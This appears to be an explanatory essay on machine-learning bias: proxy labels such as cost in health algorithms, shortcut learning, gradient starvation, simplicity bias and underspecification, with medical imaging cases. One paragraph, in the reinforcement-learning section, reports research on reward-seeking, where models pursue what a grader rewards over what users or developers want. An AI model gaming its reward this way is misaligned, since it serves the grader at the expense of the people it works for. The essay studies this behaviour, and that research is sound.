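Suppose two people each have a 2% chance of a stroke next year. If the first had a stroke, there is a 90% chance they would seek care and then a 90% chance a doctor would diagnose it correctly, so their chance of a recorded stroke is 1.62%. The second has a 60% chance of seeking care and then a 70% chance of a correct diagnosis, so their chance of a recorded stroke is 0.84%. A model that perfectly predicted the label, recorded stroke, would therefore give the first person almost twice the risk of the second. Sinusitis would help the model make this distinction, both on the training data and on a held-out test.

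In *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, Philip and Ozkaya (2024) found that emergency doctors in Florida were about twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in a non-Black one, mostly because they tested Black patients less often. Strokes are unusual in that researchers can work out afterwards that a patient had one, even if the first doctor missed it. Many illnesses can't be checked this way. For example, a silent heart attack can do lasting damage without the patient realising what happened (Discover, *How Bias Can Creep Into Health Care Algorithms and Data*). If no doctor diagnoses it, it never enters the patient's record.

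*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that bias from badly measured proxies is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. Comparing predictions with labels can reveal poor accuracy for a minority group, but not a diagnosis missing from the labels.

The same objection applies to the count of chronic conditions in the care-management study. If doctors missed more illness among Black patients, the difference between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions understates the real gap, and a model trained to predict diagnosed conditions would still rank some sick people too low. The laboratory results give some reassurance because a blood test doesn't depend on a doctor's judgement, but only patients who were tested have results. Diagnoses are still probably a better label for this purpose than spending, which depends on everything that leads to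 a diagnosis and also on which treatment the doctor offers, whether the patient accepts it, and what it costs.

### When an extra feature does harm

If a hospital has no good measure of need and must train on cost, it can still choose which features to use. Developers often include everything they have, assuming training will give little weight to whatever doesn't help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that when the label is a biased proxy, extra features can make predictions of the true outcome worse.

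Two invented patients each cost their insurer $4,000 last year. One is an accountant who lives beside a clinic. She needed $3,000 of care and had another $1,000 of check-ups and scans because they were convenient. The other is a cleaner who lives two bus rides from the clinic and loses pay whenever he sees a doctor. He needed $5,000 of care and went without $1,000 of it. In this example, the average patient needs $4,000 of care a year, each person's need moves halfway back to that average by the following year, and their access to care stays the same.

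| Patient | Care needed last year | Spending last year | Care needed next year | Spending next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | $3,000 | $4,000 | $3,500 | $4,500 |
| Cleaner | $5,000 | $4,000 | $4,500 | $3,500 |

A model that uses only past spending can't distinguish the accountant from the cleaner. If the patients who cost $4,000 are an even mix of these two types, it predicts $4,000 for both. If the model also uses the distance to the nearest clinic, it predicts $4,500 for the accountant and $3,500 for the cleaner, which is exactly what they will spend. But as estimates of need, its predictions are now wrong by $1,000 instead of $500, and it ranks the accountant above the cleaner, who needs more care.

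The theorem covers the general case. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the features already in the model, and Z the extra feature or features. The simple model predicts the average proxy for people with the same X, written Ŷ(X) = E[Y′ | X]. The complex model also uses Z, so Ŷ(X, Z) = E[Y′ | X, Z]. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that

E[(Ŷ(X, Z) − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ(X) − Y)²] = G − 2C

where

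G = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)]

C = E[Cov(Ŷ(X, Z), Y | X)]

The left-hand side is the change in squared error on the true outcome when Z is added. G is the improvement in predicting the proxy, which can't be negative. C measures whether, among people with the same X, those with higher predictions from the complex model tend to have higher true outcomes. Adding Z makes predictions of the true outcome worse if C is less than half of G. This includes any case where C is zero or negative, provided that Z changes the predictions at all.

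For the accountant and the cleaner, with amounts in thousands of dollars, G is 0.25 and C is −0.25, so the squared error on need rises by 0.75, from 0.25 to 1. If the label were need itself, C would equal G and the error would change by −G, so more information could only help.

A corollary gives a simpler condition for a single extra feature, Z, when the complex model has the form f(X) + cZ and differs from the simple one. Leaving Z out then gives better predictions of the true outcome if, on average among people with the same X, Z is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other, or is uncorrelated with the true outcome. Among patients with equal past spending, living near a clinic goes with higher future spending but lower need, so the hospital should leave it out.

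That conclusion depends on why people live where they do. If the clinic stood next to a retirement village, people living nearby might need far more care than others, and including distance could improve predictions of need. The usual advice also holds when the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, but problems arise when the errors are related to the features.

A developer can calculate the correlation with the proxy from the data, but usually not the correlation with the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues faced this problem in their other example, where arrest is the proxy and crime the true outcome. In a heavily policed area, it takes fewer offences to build up an equally long arrest record. Nobody knows how many offences the 25,918 arrested people in their data went on to commit, so the researchers simulated those numbers under a range of assumptions.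 Leaving out location helped under some assumptions and hurt under others.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues ran a more direct test with health data, using the synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future cost. The complex model used 150 predictors, including past spending, age, sex, race and current health, while the simple one used only the 128 that described current health. For each model, they then counted the patients it would have enrolled who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size they tried, the simple model would have enrolled more of these patients, and more Black patients.

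This is good evidence that deleting features can help even when the label can't be changed. It doesn't identify which of the 22 deleted predictors caused the harm, and some of them might have been useful alone. The test also uses diagnosed diseases as the ground truth, so it can't detect harm to people whose diseases were undiagnosed.

Given a choice, a hospital should still change the label before deleting features. Distance to the clinic contains information about need, since the cleaner's $4,000 in spending suggests more serious illness than the accountant's. A model trained to predict need could use this information correctly.

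### Comparing labels on a small sample

Collecting a better label can be expensive, so it would be useful to compare the candidates before building a full model. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) propose a method for this, called AEquity, in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*. They tried it on the three labels from the care-management study, using a sample of 1,024 patients (about 3% of the available data) with equal numbers of Black and White patients.

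They reasoned that if a label picks out high-risk patients fairly, the Black and White patients it picks out should resemble each other. To compare the two groups, they trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. They used increasing numbers of patients from each group, recorded how quickly the reconstruction error fell, and estimated how many patients the network would need to learn each group's patterns. The AEquity value is the base-2 logarithm of that number, so a difference of 1 between two groups means that one requires twice as many patients as the other.

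With total cost as the label, the values for high-risk Black and White patients differed by 0.47, so one group required nearly 40% more patients than the other. The difference was also statistically significant for avoidable cost, but not for chronic conditions. AEquity therefore supported using chronic conditions as the label, as the full study did, but with far less data. Among low-risk patients, the two groups differed on all three labels, though least on chronic conditions.

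Despite this success, the method can only compare labels that somebody has already thought of and recorded, and Gulamali and colleagues accept that it can't pinpoint why a dataset is biased. More importantly, it tests whether groups resemble each other, not whether a label measures need accurately, so a label that overlooked the same illnesses in both groups could pass. The researchers also already knew which label was better in this case, which makes it a weaker test than a new problem would be.

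### Use of care as a target since 2019

Developers have continued to predict how much care people use, of which cost is only one measure. Wang and colleagues reviewed four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, including two of the most studied and part of a widely used commercial system. They objected that readmission, like cost, measures use of care rather than need. A person who can't get to a hospital won't be readmitted, however ill they are. They found no validation studies of these models that compared performance for Black and White patients.

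*Correcting historical bias in machine learning predictions of healthcare utilization in India* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much unequal access to care can affect predictions. Using a survey of 55,698 people aged 45 and over, the researchers trained one model on everyone and another only on people with no reported unmet need for health care. The first model predicted 137,488 outpatient visits in total, very close to the 137,301 in the data. The second predicted about 9% more outpatient visits and 10% more hospital admissions. Its predicted admissions were 28% higher for poorer people but only 1% higher for better-off people.

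These differences don't isolate the effect of access, because people without unmet needs may differ from the rest in other ways. When Lee and colleagues removed the question about unmet need from the features, the overall differences fell to between 6% and 7%. Training on people with better access leaves the target unchanged, so the model still predicts visits rather than illness. Lee and colleagues built these models for research, and their study doesn't measure how many care programmes in use still choose patients by predicted cost.

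## Why training settles on the easiest predictive signal

The care-management score failed because its target was wrong, but a model can also learn the wrong rule for a good target. Suppose the hypothetical lender does want to know who will fall 90 days behind, and has recorded every case correctly. Training may still produce a model that depends on the hour of application and makes little use of cash flow, even if cash flow predicts default just as well. This can happen because of how training searches for a rule and how much data it has.

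### How an easy signal gets ahead

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. A network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at small random values. At each step, the computer calculates each weight's gradient, which is how quickly the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, moving those with the largest gradients furthest, and repeats this thousands of times.

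Take an extreme version of the lender's records, in which every borrower who failed to repay had applied at night and had also run short of money, and no other borrower had done either. Each signal alone identifies every defaulter. But the hour is a single entry in the record, while a network has to work out the shortage of money from a year of transactions. A crude way to represent this difference is to give the easier signal larger numbers. Let the clock signal be 3 for a night application and −3 for any other, and let the cash-flow signal be 1 for a borrower who ran short and −1 for anyone else. The model computes a score,

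s = a × clock + b × cash flow

and turns it into a probability of non-repayment, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Both weights, a and b, start at zero here, so the model begins by giving everyone a probability of 0.5.

Networks that sort cases into classes usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. In this example, each small step changes the weights by

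change in a = η × 3 × (1 − p)

change in b = η × 1 × (1 − p)

The learning rate, η, sets the step size, and 1 − p is the remaining error. At first p is 0.5, so a grows by 1.5η and b by 0.5η. The weight on the clock grows three times as fast, and the clock signal is also three times as large, so it contributes nine times as much to the score as the other signal. By the time p reaches 0.99, a is about 1.38 and b about 0.46. Each step now changes them by only 0.03η and 0.01η, a fiftieth of the first step. The model is right about every past loan, so little error remains and b barely grows.

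If the lender had deleted the clock, b would have grown to 4.6, ten times as high, before the model reached the same confidence. Cash flow was just as predictive with the clock present, but the clock had removed the error that would have increased b further. When the two signals disagree, as they do for a new applicant with healthy finances who applies at night, the score is 4.14 − 0.46 = 3.68, and the model predicts a 98% chance of default.

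Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They described it as frequent features preventing a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. Let s₁ be the strength of one feature in the training data, and let z₂ be the network's response to another feature once training has finished. The first feature starves the second if

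dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

When two features of unequal strength overlap in the same cases, making one stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. This has been proved for a simplified network trained with cross-entropy loss.

Pezeshki and colleagues also demonstrated this with a network of 500 hidden units trained to separate two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the classes. Now the network used only the horizontal position, although a curved boundary would have left more room on both sides. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard techniques against overfitting (fitting chance patterns in the training data) made no difference.

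Starvation would be much less complete in the lender's real records. Three-quarters of the night applicants repaid, so a model that uses only the time of application still makes large errors, which later training steps can reduce by using cash flow. Starvation is strongest when the easy signal is nearly perfect on the training data.

### Experiments with several valid signals

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how strongly training can favor simple features. They counted a feature as simpler if the boundary needed to separate the classes had fewer straight pieces. In one of their datasets, each case had 50 features, and any one of them was enough to classify every case correctly. The simplest feature needed only a single cut-off to separate the classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so a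 rule needed four cut-offs.

Researchers tested which features a trained network used by replacing some of them in each test case with values from randomly chosen cases, which broke their link with the label. The network still ranked the cases perfectly when all 49 complex features were replaced, but did no better than guessing when the simple feature was replaced. Even with 249 complex features and one simple one, the network used only the simple one. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, so the complex features were not too difficult to learn.

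In one experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four well-known image networks trained on 50,000 of these pictures relied entirely on the digits. One of the four, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Networks can rely on an easy signal even when others are more accurate. In another dataset, the simple feature could classify at most 95% of cases correctly, while each of the complex features could classify all of them. The networks still used only the simple feature, and classified about 95% of test cases and between 98% and 99.9% of training cases correctly. They had probably memorised most of the training cases that the simple feature got wrong, which would have removed the remaining pressure to learn a better one. A developer who saw only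 the test score would have had no reason to suspect that 100% was possible.

Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to bring out the effect, so their results can't show how common it is. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues extended the theory to a much broader class of data, though only for very wide networks with one hidden layer. They also found a form of the bias in networks trained to classify real photographs. These networks depended on a small part of the information in each picture, even though other networks could classify the pictures accurately from the rest.

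A network can still use a harder signal when the easy one leaves more than one possible answer. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) paired each handwritten digit with two kinds of photograph and labeled each pair by its photograph. For example, the digit 1 appeared only with cars and cats. On new pairings that included a 1, the network predicted "car" or "cat" 99.7% of the time, and it classified 99% of the dog photographs paired with a 1 as cats. In effect, it used the digit to narrow the options to two and the photograph to choose between them. A loan model could similarly use the clock to sort applicants into broad groups and cash flow to rank them within each group. The digit and photograph data were also artificial, and Du warns that such a neat hierarchy may be hard to observe in practice.

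In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues separated two properties that earlier work had often mixed together. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated data from two hidden quantities, a core feature that indicated the right class 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was usually less reliable. They scaled up the shortcut to make it more available, then blended both features into 100 input numbers. They trained each network on 3,200 cases.

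Even the best possible classifier would make some use of the shortcut in these data, so Hermann and colleagues counted only a network's reliance beyond that level as bias. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied too heavily on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. For example, a shortcut with 85% predictivity produced a bias when it was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. Deeper networks had a larger bias.

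The same thing happened in images where the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the class. When the circle covered four times the area of the square, a standard image network relied too much on the circle's colour, even when the square's colour was a better predictor. This may help explain why image models so often use backgrounds, which fill more of a picture than the object does.

Linear models, which add up weighted features, had little of this bias. The clock example above is also linear, but its bias depends on both signals being perfect. If each were sometimes wrong, some error would always remain, and training would correct the weights after enough steps.

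### Simplicity and the amount of data

Gradient starvation doesn't explain how much data it would take to escape a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account that does. Imagine sending somebody the list of which borrowers defaulted, when they already have all the applications. One way is to send a prediction rule, followed by whatever information the recipient needs to correct its predictions. A simple rule takes few bits to describe but leaves more to correct. If the rule gives probability p to what actually happened, that label takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident mistake costs a lot. Measured against the best possible predictor, the cost of a rule is

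total cost = L + N × D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of cases, and D is the average number of excess bits per case. Marty and colleagues hypothesize that training tends to end at the rule with the smallest L + ND, although it doesn't calculate this sum.

Suppose, unlike before, that cash flow predicts default slightly better than the hour of application. The hour rule takes 200 bits to describe and loses 0.05 bits per loan. The cash-flow rule takes 8,200 bits, because it has to extract a pattern from twelve months of transactions, but loses nothing. With 100,000 loans, the hour rule costs 200 + 5,000 = 5,200 bits and the cash-flow rule costs 8,200, so training selects the hour. The costs are equal when

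N = (8,200 − 200) / 0.05 = 160,000

Above 160,000 loans, the cash-flow rule is cheaper.

The lender could collect another 60,000 similar loans, but more varied data would help more. Adding loans from years without the television adverts would make the hour a weaker predictor across the whole dataset. If the hour rule then lost 0.2 bits per loan, training would switch away from it at 40,000 loans, which is fewer than the lender already has.

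Past a certain point, however, more data can favour a complex rule that is unreliable in a different way. Suppose each application also carries a code showing which of thousands of websites referred the applicant. Some of these websites happen to attract people in financial trouble, but their audiences change every few months. A rule that combines cash flow with the codes predicts past defaults best of all, and takes 28,200 bits to describe. Compared with that rule, the cash-flow rule loses 0.01 bits per loan and the hour rule loses 0.06.

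| Rule | Bits to describe | Excess bits per loan | Total, 100,000 loans | Total, 1 million loans | Total, 3 million loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour of application | 200 | 0.06 | 6,200 | 60,200 | 180,200 |
| Cash flow | 8,200 | 0.01 | 9,200 | 18,200 | 38,200 |
| Cash flow and referral codes | 28,200 | 0 | 28,200 | 28,200 | 28,200 |

The hour rule gives the shortest total description with 100,000 loans, the cash-flow rule with 1 million, and the rule with referral codes with 3 million. Above 2 million loans, the small reduction in length that the codes bring on each loan adds up to more than the length needed to describe them. The lender then gets a model that will go wrong when the websites change.

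Marty and colleagues tested both kinds of switch by training networks to predict whether a handwritten digit was below or above five. Each picture also had a colour, which was a simple but unreliable cue, and a watermark, which was highly predictive but required the network to memorise many different patterns. To estimate L for each cue, they trained networks on data in which only that cue was informative, and added up the excess loss before the network had learned it. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few cases. They then calculated the dataset sizes at which networks should switch cues. The correlation between the predicted and observed sizes was 0.976.

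The agreement is impressive, but the setting suits the theory. The calculation assumes that each rule uses a separate set of features, so it predicts sudden switches, whereas the networks changed gradually and used a mixture of cues near the switching points. Loan features overlap far more than a digit and its colour do. A lender also could not look up the 8,200-bit figure for a real cash-flow rule. It would have to estimate the figure by training models on separate signals, and by then it would already suspect that its model relied on the clock.

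### Penalties and the speed of learning

Using a linear model doesn't always avoid the problem for a lender, though Hermann and colleagues' result might suggest it would. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) shows why. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which usually improves predictions on new cases by making the model less sensitive to chance patterns. But the penalty also tends to spread the model's weight across correlated features.

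Suppose two features have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8. The outcome depends only on the core feature, with a weight of 1, so the spurious feature should have a weight of 0. Training on unlimited data without a penalty finds exactly these weights. With a penalty of 0.2 times the sum of the squared weights, the best weights become 0.7 for the core feature and 0.2 for the spurious one. These weights have a smaller sum of squares, and the predictions lose little accuracy because the features usually move together.

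Bombari and Mondelli studied the general case, with many features and limited data. To measure reliance on the spurious part of the input, they replaced the core part with an unrelated one and checked whether the prediction still followed the original label. Without a penalty, this reliance averages zero. They proved that at the penalty with the lowest test loss, reliance is positive and still rising as the penalty increases. So a developer who follows the usual good practice of choosing the penalty on held-out data will get a model that depends partly on the spurious feature. The proof assumes that the data follow a bell-shaped distribution, but experiments on coloured digits and photographs gave similar results.

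Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain the head start of a shortcut without relying on starvation. For a very wide network with squared loss, theorists can break the training error down into separate components, or directions. The error in direction i after time t is

error at time t = e^(−ηλᵢt) × error at the start

The eigenvalue λᵢ sets how fast the network learns that direction. If one direction's eigenvalue is ten times another's, then when the error in the faster direction has fallen to 1% of its original size, the error in the slower one is still at 63%.

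Lim and colleagues analysed linear networks trained on clustered data and found that larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues. In one widely used set of bird photographs, 95% of the water birds in the training pictures have water behind them, so the background forms the dominant clusters and the network learns it first. If the pictures within each cluster vary, the background also keeps a larger influence after training. This remained true when the researchers penalised overconfident predictions, a method designed to counter gradient starvation, which suggests that starvation isn't the only cause. They found similar patterns in experiments with larger, non-linear networks.

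The number of examples used at each training step can affect how much a network relies on a shortcut. In experiments on coloured digits, Li and colleagues found that networks learned the colour rapidly at the start of training and the shape only later. Their theory predicts that using the full dataset at every step favours the shortcut, such as colour, while using small random batches favours the core feature, such as shape. In their experiments, smaller batches reduced reliance on the shortcut, and random noise in the images increased it. The theory assumes that a network has separate parts for the two features, which may not be true of ordinary networks.

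### Boosted trees and tabular data

Most of this evidence comes from neural networks trained on pictures or artificial data. Credit and health records are tables, for which developers often use boosted trees. A decision tree splits cases by a series of questions, such as whether an application arrived before five in the morning. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier trees.

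Some of the reasoning should carry over. Once the early trees have used the clock to remove part of the error, less remains for later trees to remove with cash flow, much as in gradient starvation. Training also usually adds one split at a time, chosen by how much it immediately reduces the error. A single split on the clock can reduce it. If the lender supplies twelve monthly balances, a tree needs several splits to identify borrowers who ran short in at least three months, and the first of them may barely reduce the error. If the lender counts the bad months itself and supplies the count as a single column, cash flow becomes about as easy to use as the clock.

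Other results don't carry over to trees. A tree's splits depend only on the order of a feature's values, so making a feature more available by multiplying it by 64 has no effect. The theorems about gradient descent on weights don't apply either. And because the signals in credit data are weak, the early trees leave plenty of error, which later trees can reduce by using cash flow.

Direct evidence on tabular data is more limited, and Caron, Müller and Kriebel (2025) consider the problem underexplored there compared with images and text. In *Detecting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Bias in Machine Learning*, they used simulated and real tables to show that models relying on shortcuts can fail when the data changes. The algorithm-selection models of Tanaka and colleagues, which did badly on stretched problems, also took tabular input, in the form of lists of calculated features.

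Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether models predict better in new domains when they use only features that causally influence the outcome. They took 16 prediction tasks from areas including health, employment and education, and for each task trained models in one domain and tested them in another. Models using all the features were more accurate than models restricted to causal features, both in the original domain and in the new ones. If the other features had mostly been shortcuts that fail elsewhere, the restricted models should have done better in new domains.

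A feature can keep predicting an outcome without causing it, and this result is a good reason not to delete every non-causal feature from a credit model. But it doesn't make the clock safe to use. The lender's problem arose when the adverts ended, and a signal that survives a move between many domains can still fail after a change like that. Nastl and Hardt also say that causal methods might do better on other datasets.

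### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Simplicity bias makes training more likely to find some rules than others, but it doesn't always determine which one it finds. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out performance. The stated goal then gives no basis for choosing between them, so the model the developer gets depends on small technical choices, including the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

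In an underspecified problem, a model that ignores the hour of application would score just as well as one that uses it, but the lender may still get the one that uses it. If the hour adds information that cash flow lacks, however, every training run will push towards using it.

D'Amour and colleagues examined a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition by comparing blood levels of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. Most patients have this test in the morning, with a routine set of other tests. Patients who need closer monitoring may have extra tests at other times, often in a smaller set for urgent use. The timing and choice of tests therefore carry information about how worried the staff are. That information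 helps prediction, but it depends on a hospital's routines and could change with the staff rota.

The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, using three types of network and five random seeds for each. On the ordinary test, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that rewards finding cases without raising too many false alarms. They then altered the test records, first by shifting the time of day of all the entries, and then by also removing blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. A model that relied only on the patient's physical condition should have given much the same predictions as before.

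Performance fell, and the scores of the 15 versions spread further apart. D'Amour and colleagues compared two versions that differed only in their random seed and found that one was far more sensitive to the changes than the other. Some decisions about which patients to flag changed in both versions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. The ordinary test would have given a hospital no reason to prefer either version.

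The alterations were an imperfect test because kidney function varies over the day and the blood tests that the researchers removed contain some medical information. Even an ideal model might therefore have changed its predictions slightly. But that doesn't explain why two versions with almost the same score reacted so differently. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so at least some of the dependence on timing was unnecessary.

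The pattern appears in language models as well as in hospital records. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 versions of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The versions' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on the standard test, but by much more on most of the harder tests designed to expose shortcuts. A version's rank on the standard test was usually a poor guide to its rank on the harder ones.

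A good result from one training run is therefore weak evidence about the lender's next run, even with the same data and settings. If the lender retrains the model every month, how much the model depends on the clock could change while its test score stays the same.

### The case for simplicity bias

Simplicity bias can help a network generalise, so it would be a mistake to remove it altogether. A large network often has more weights than training cases, and can fit even random labels. Without some tendency towards simple rules, it might memorise the lender's 100,000 loans and predict poorly on new ones. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggested that gradient starvation may be part of the reason neural networks generalise so well, since training reaches the simplest explanation first. Pezeshki and colleagues similarly argued that if the dominant feature in the training data also dominates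 in use, starvation prevents the network from learning weaker features that would only lead to overfitting.

Shah and colleagues argue that simplicity bias can reduce accuracy even on new cases from the same source as the training data, as it did when their networks relied on a simple feature that was 95% accurate and ignored complex features that were perfectly accurate. This result doesn't show that a network without the bias would do better on ordinary data, where most complex patterns aren't perfect predictors and many are coincidences.

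Marty and colleagues' account shows when simplicity bias helps. It hurts the lender when the clock is easier to learn than cash flow, and helps when the alternative to cash flow is a rule with thousands of referral codes. In their experiments, networks relied most on the shape of the digit at intermediate dataset sizes, when they had enough data to stop depending on colour but too little to learn the watermarks. Simplicity bias protected them from relying on the watermarks in that range. So the objection is right that the bias can be useful, but only when the intended signal is simpler than the unreliable ones. A lender can't assume that it is, but can make it simpler, for example by calculating the number of bad months in advance.

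### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from scores for its own actions instead of from a fixed table of labels. One strategy that can score well on many tasks is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and doing that, whether or not users want it. In the lender's case, loans from other years make the clock less useful, but training on more varied tasks may favour reward-seeking, because it mainly penalises tricks that work on only one task, and reward-seeking can work on all of them. Van der Weij and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, predict that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours general strategies like this one. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking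 via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. A model that does what it believes the grader rewards may only be assuming that users want the same thing, so they trained each version on invented documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader supposedly wanted.

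## Shortcuts in medical images and records

The hypothetical lender's records had one misleading signal, the hour of application. Medical records have many, because they reflect what the staff did as well as how ill the patient was. Besides the lungs, a chest X-ray shows traces of the machine that took it and often a small metal marker that a technician placed beside the patient to indicate left or right. A blood test has a result, a time and a reason someone ordered it. Hospitals send sicker patients to particular wards, scan them on particular machines and test them more often, so these details can help predict a diagnosis.

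The amount of data in a patient's record can itself indicate how ill the patient is. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care, using a standard scale of how ill patients are. Severely ill patients, in class 4, had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients, in class 1, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders. A model could therefore learn a good deal about these patients by counting entries, without using any test results.

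### Hospitals and scanners

If two hospitals have very different rates of a disease, a model can predict the disease well by identifying which hospital an image came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A neural network trained on X-rays from both places had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone.

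The combined score is higher because AUC measures how often a model ranks a patient with pneumonia above one without. In the combined test set, nearly three-quarters of these pairs consisted of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. Recognising the hospital is enough to rank all of those pairs correctly. A rule that ranked X-rays by hospital alone had an AUC of 0.861.

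Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which of two hospitals an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images. Metal markers on the X-rays helped, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether the difference in disease rates was responsible, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When the pneumonia rate was 5% in both halves, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those two hospital systems and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana, the third system. When the rate was 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new X-rays from those two systems and 0.641 on X-rays from Indiana.

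The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so those scores are imprecise. The network trained on all the original data from both Mount Sinai and the NIH did better in Indiana (0.815) than networks trained on data from Mount Sinai alone (0.756) or the NIH alone (0.725), so combining the data probably didn't make the network worse elsewhere. The main problem was that the ordinary held-out test greatly overestimated how well the network would do at a new hospital.

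A model trained and used at a single hospital can still learn shortcuts. Mount Sinai's emergency department and inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell every time which of the two an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the make of scanner could help a model predict it. The researchers noticed the differences between the images only after looking through them by hand.

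*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) measured how much of a model's performance could come from such clues. A network trained on hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture, detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. From the same images, networks could also identify the scanner perfectly and predict with an AUC of 0.79 whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. A model that used no images, only facts about the care process such as the department, scanner and order priority, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89.

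The researchers then changed the test set without changing the fracture network. They chose X-rays without fractures from patients who, as a group, resembled the patients with fractures. Matching on age and sex barely affected the score (0.76). Matching also on weight for height, pain and recent falls reduced it to 0.67. When they matched on the care process as well, the score fell to 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), so the network did no better than guessing.

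Badgeley and colleagues also repeated the test on another group's hip-fracture model, which scored 0.99 with or without matching. They had fewer variables to match on this time, but the result is still good evidence that a network can learn to detect the fracture itself.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers often trained detectors on images of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built such a dataset from 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The network they trained did very well on held-out X-rays from this dataset but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of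 Spain. A network trained on the Spanish X-rays also did much worse on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positive and negative examples came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues then edited the X-rays to find out what the network was using. In one experiment, they swapped the left-or-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost always had less effect.

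They also warn that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, even in X-rays from new hospitals. If the disease is more common among men at both the original and the new hospital, a model can improve its predictions at both by recognising sex, and its score at the new hospital will look like evidence that it detects disease.

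Better data collection removes some of these differences. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

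### Mammogram dates and missing follow-up

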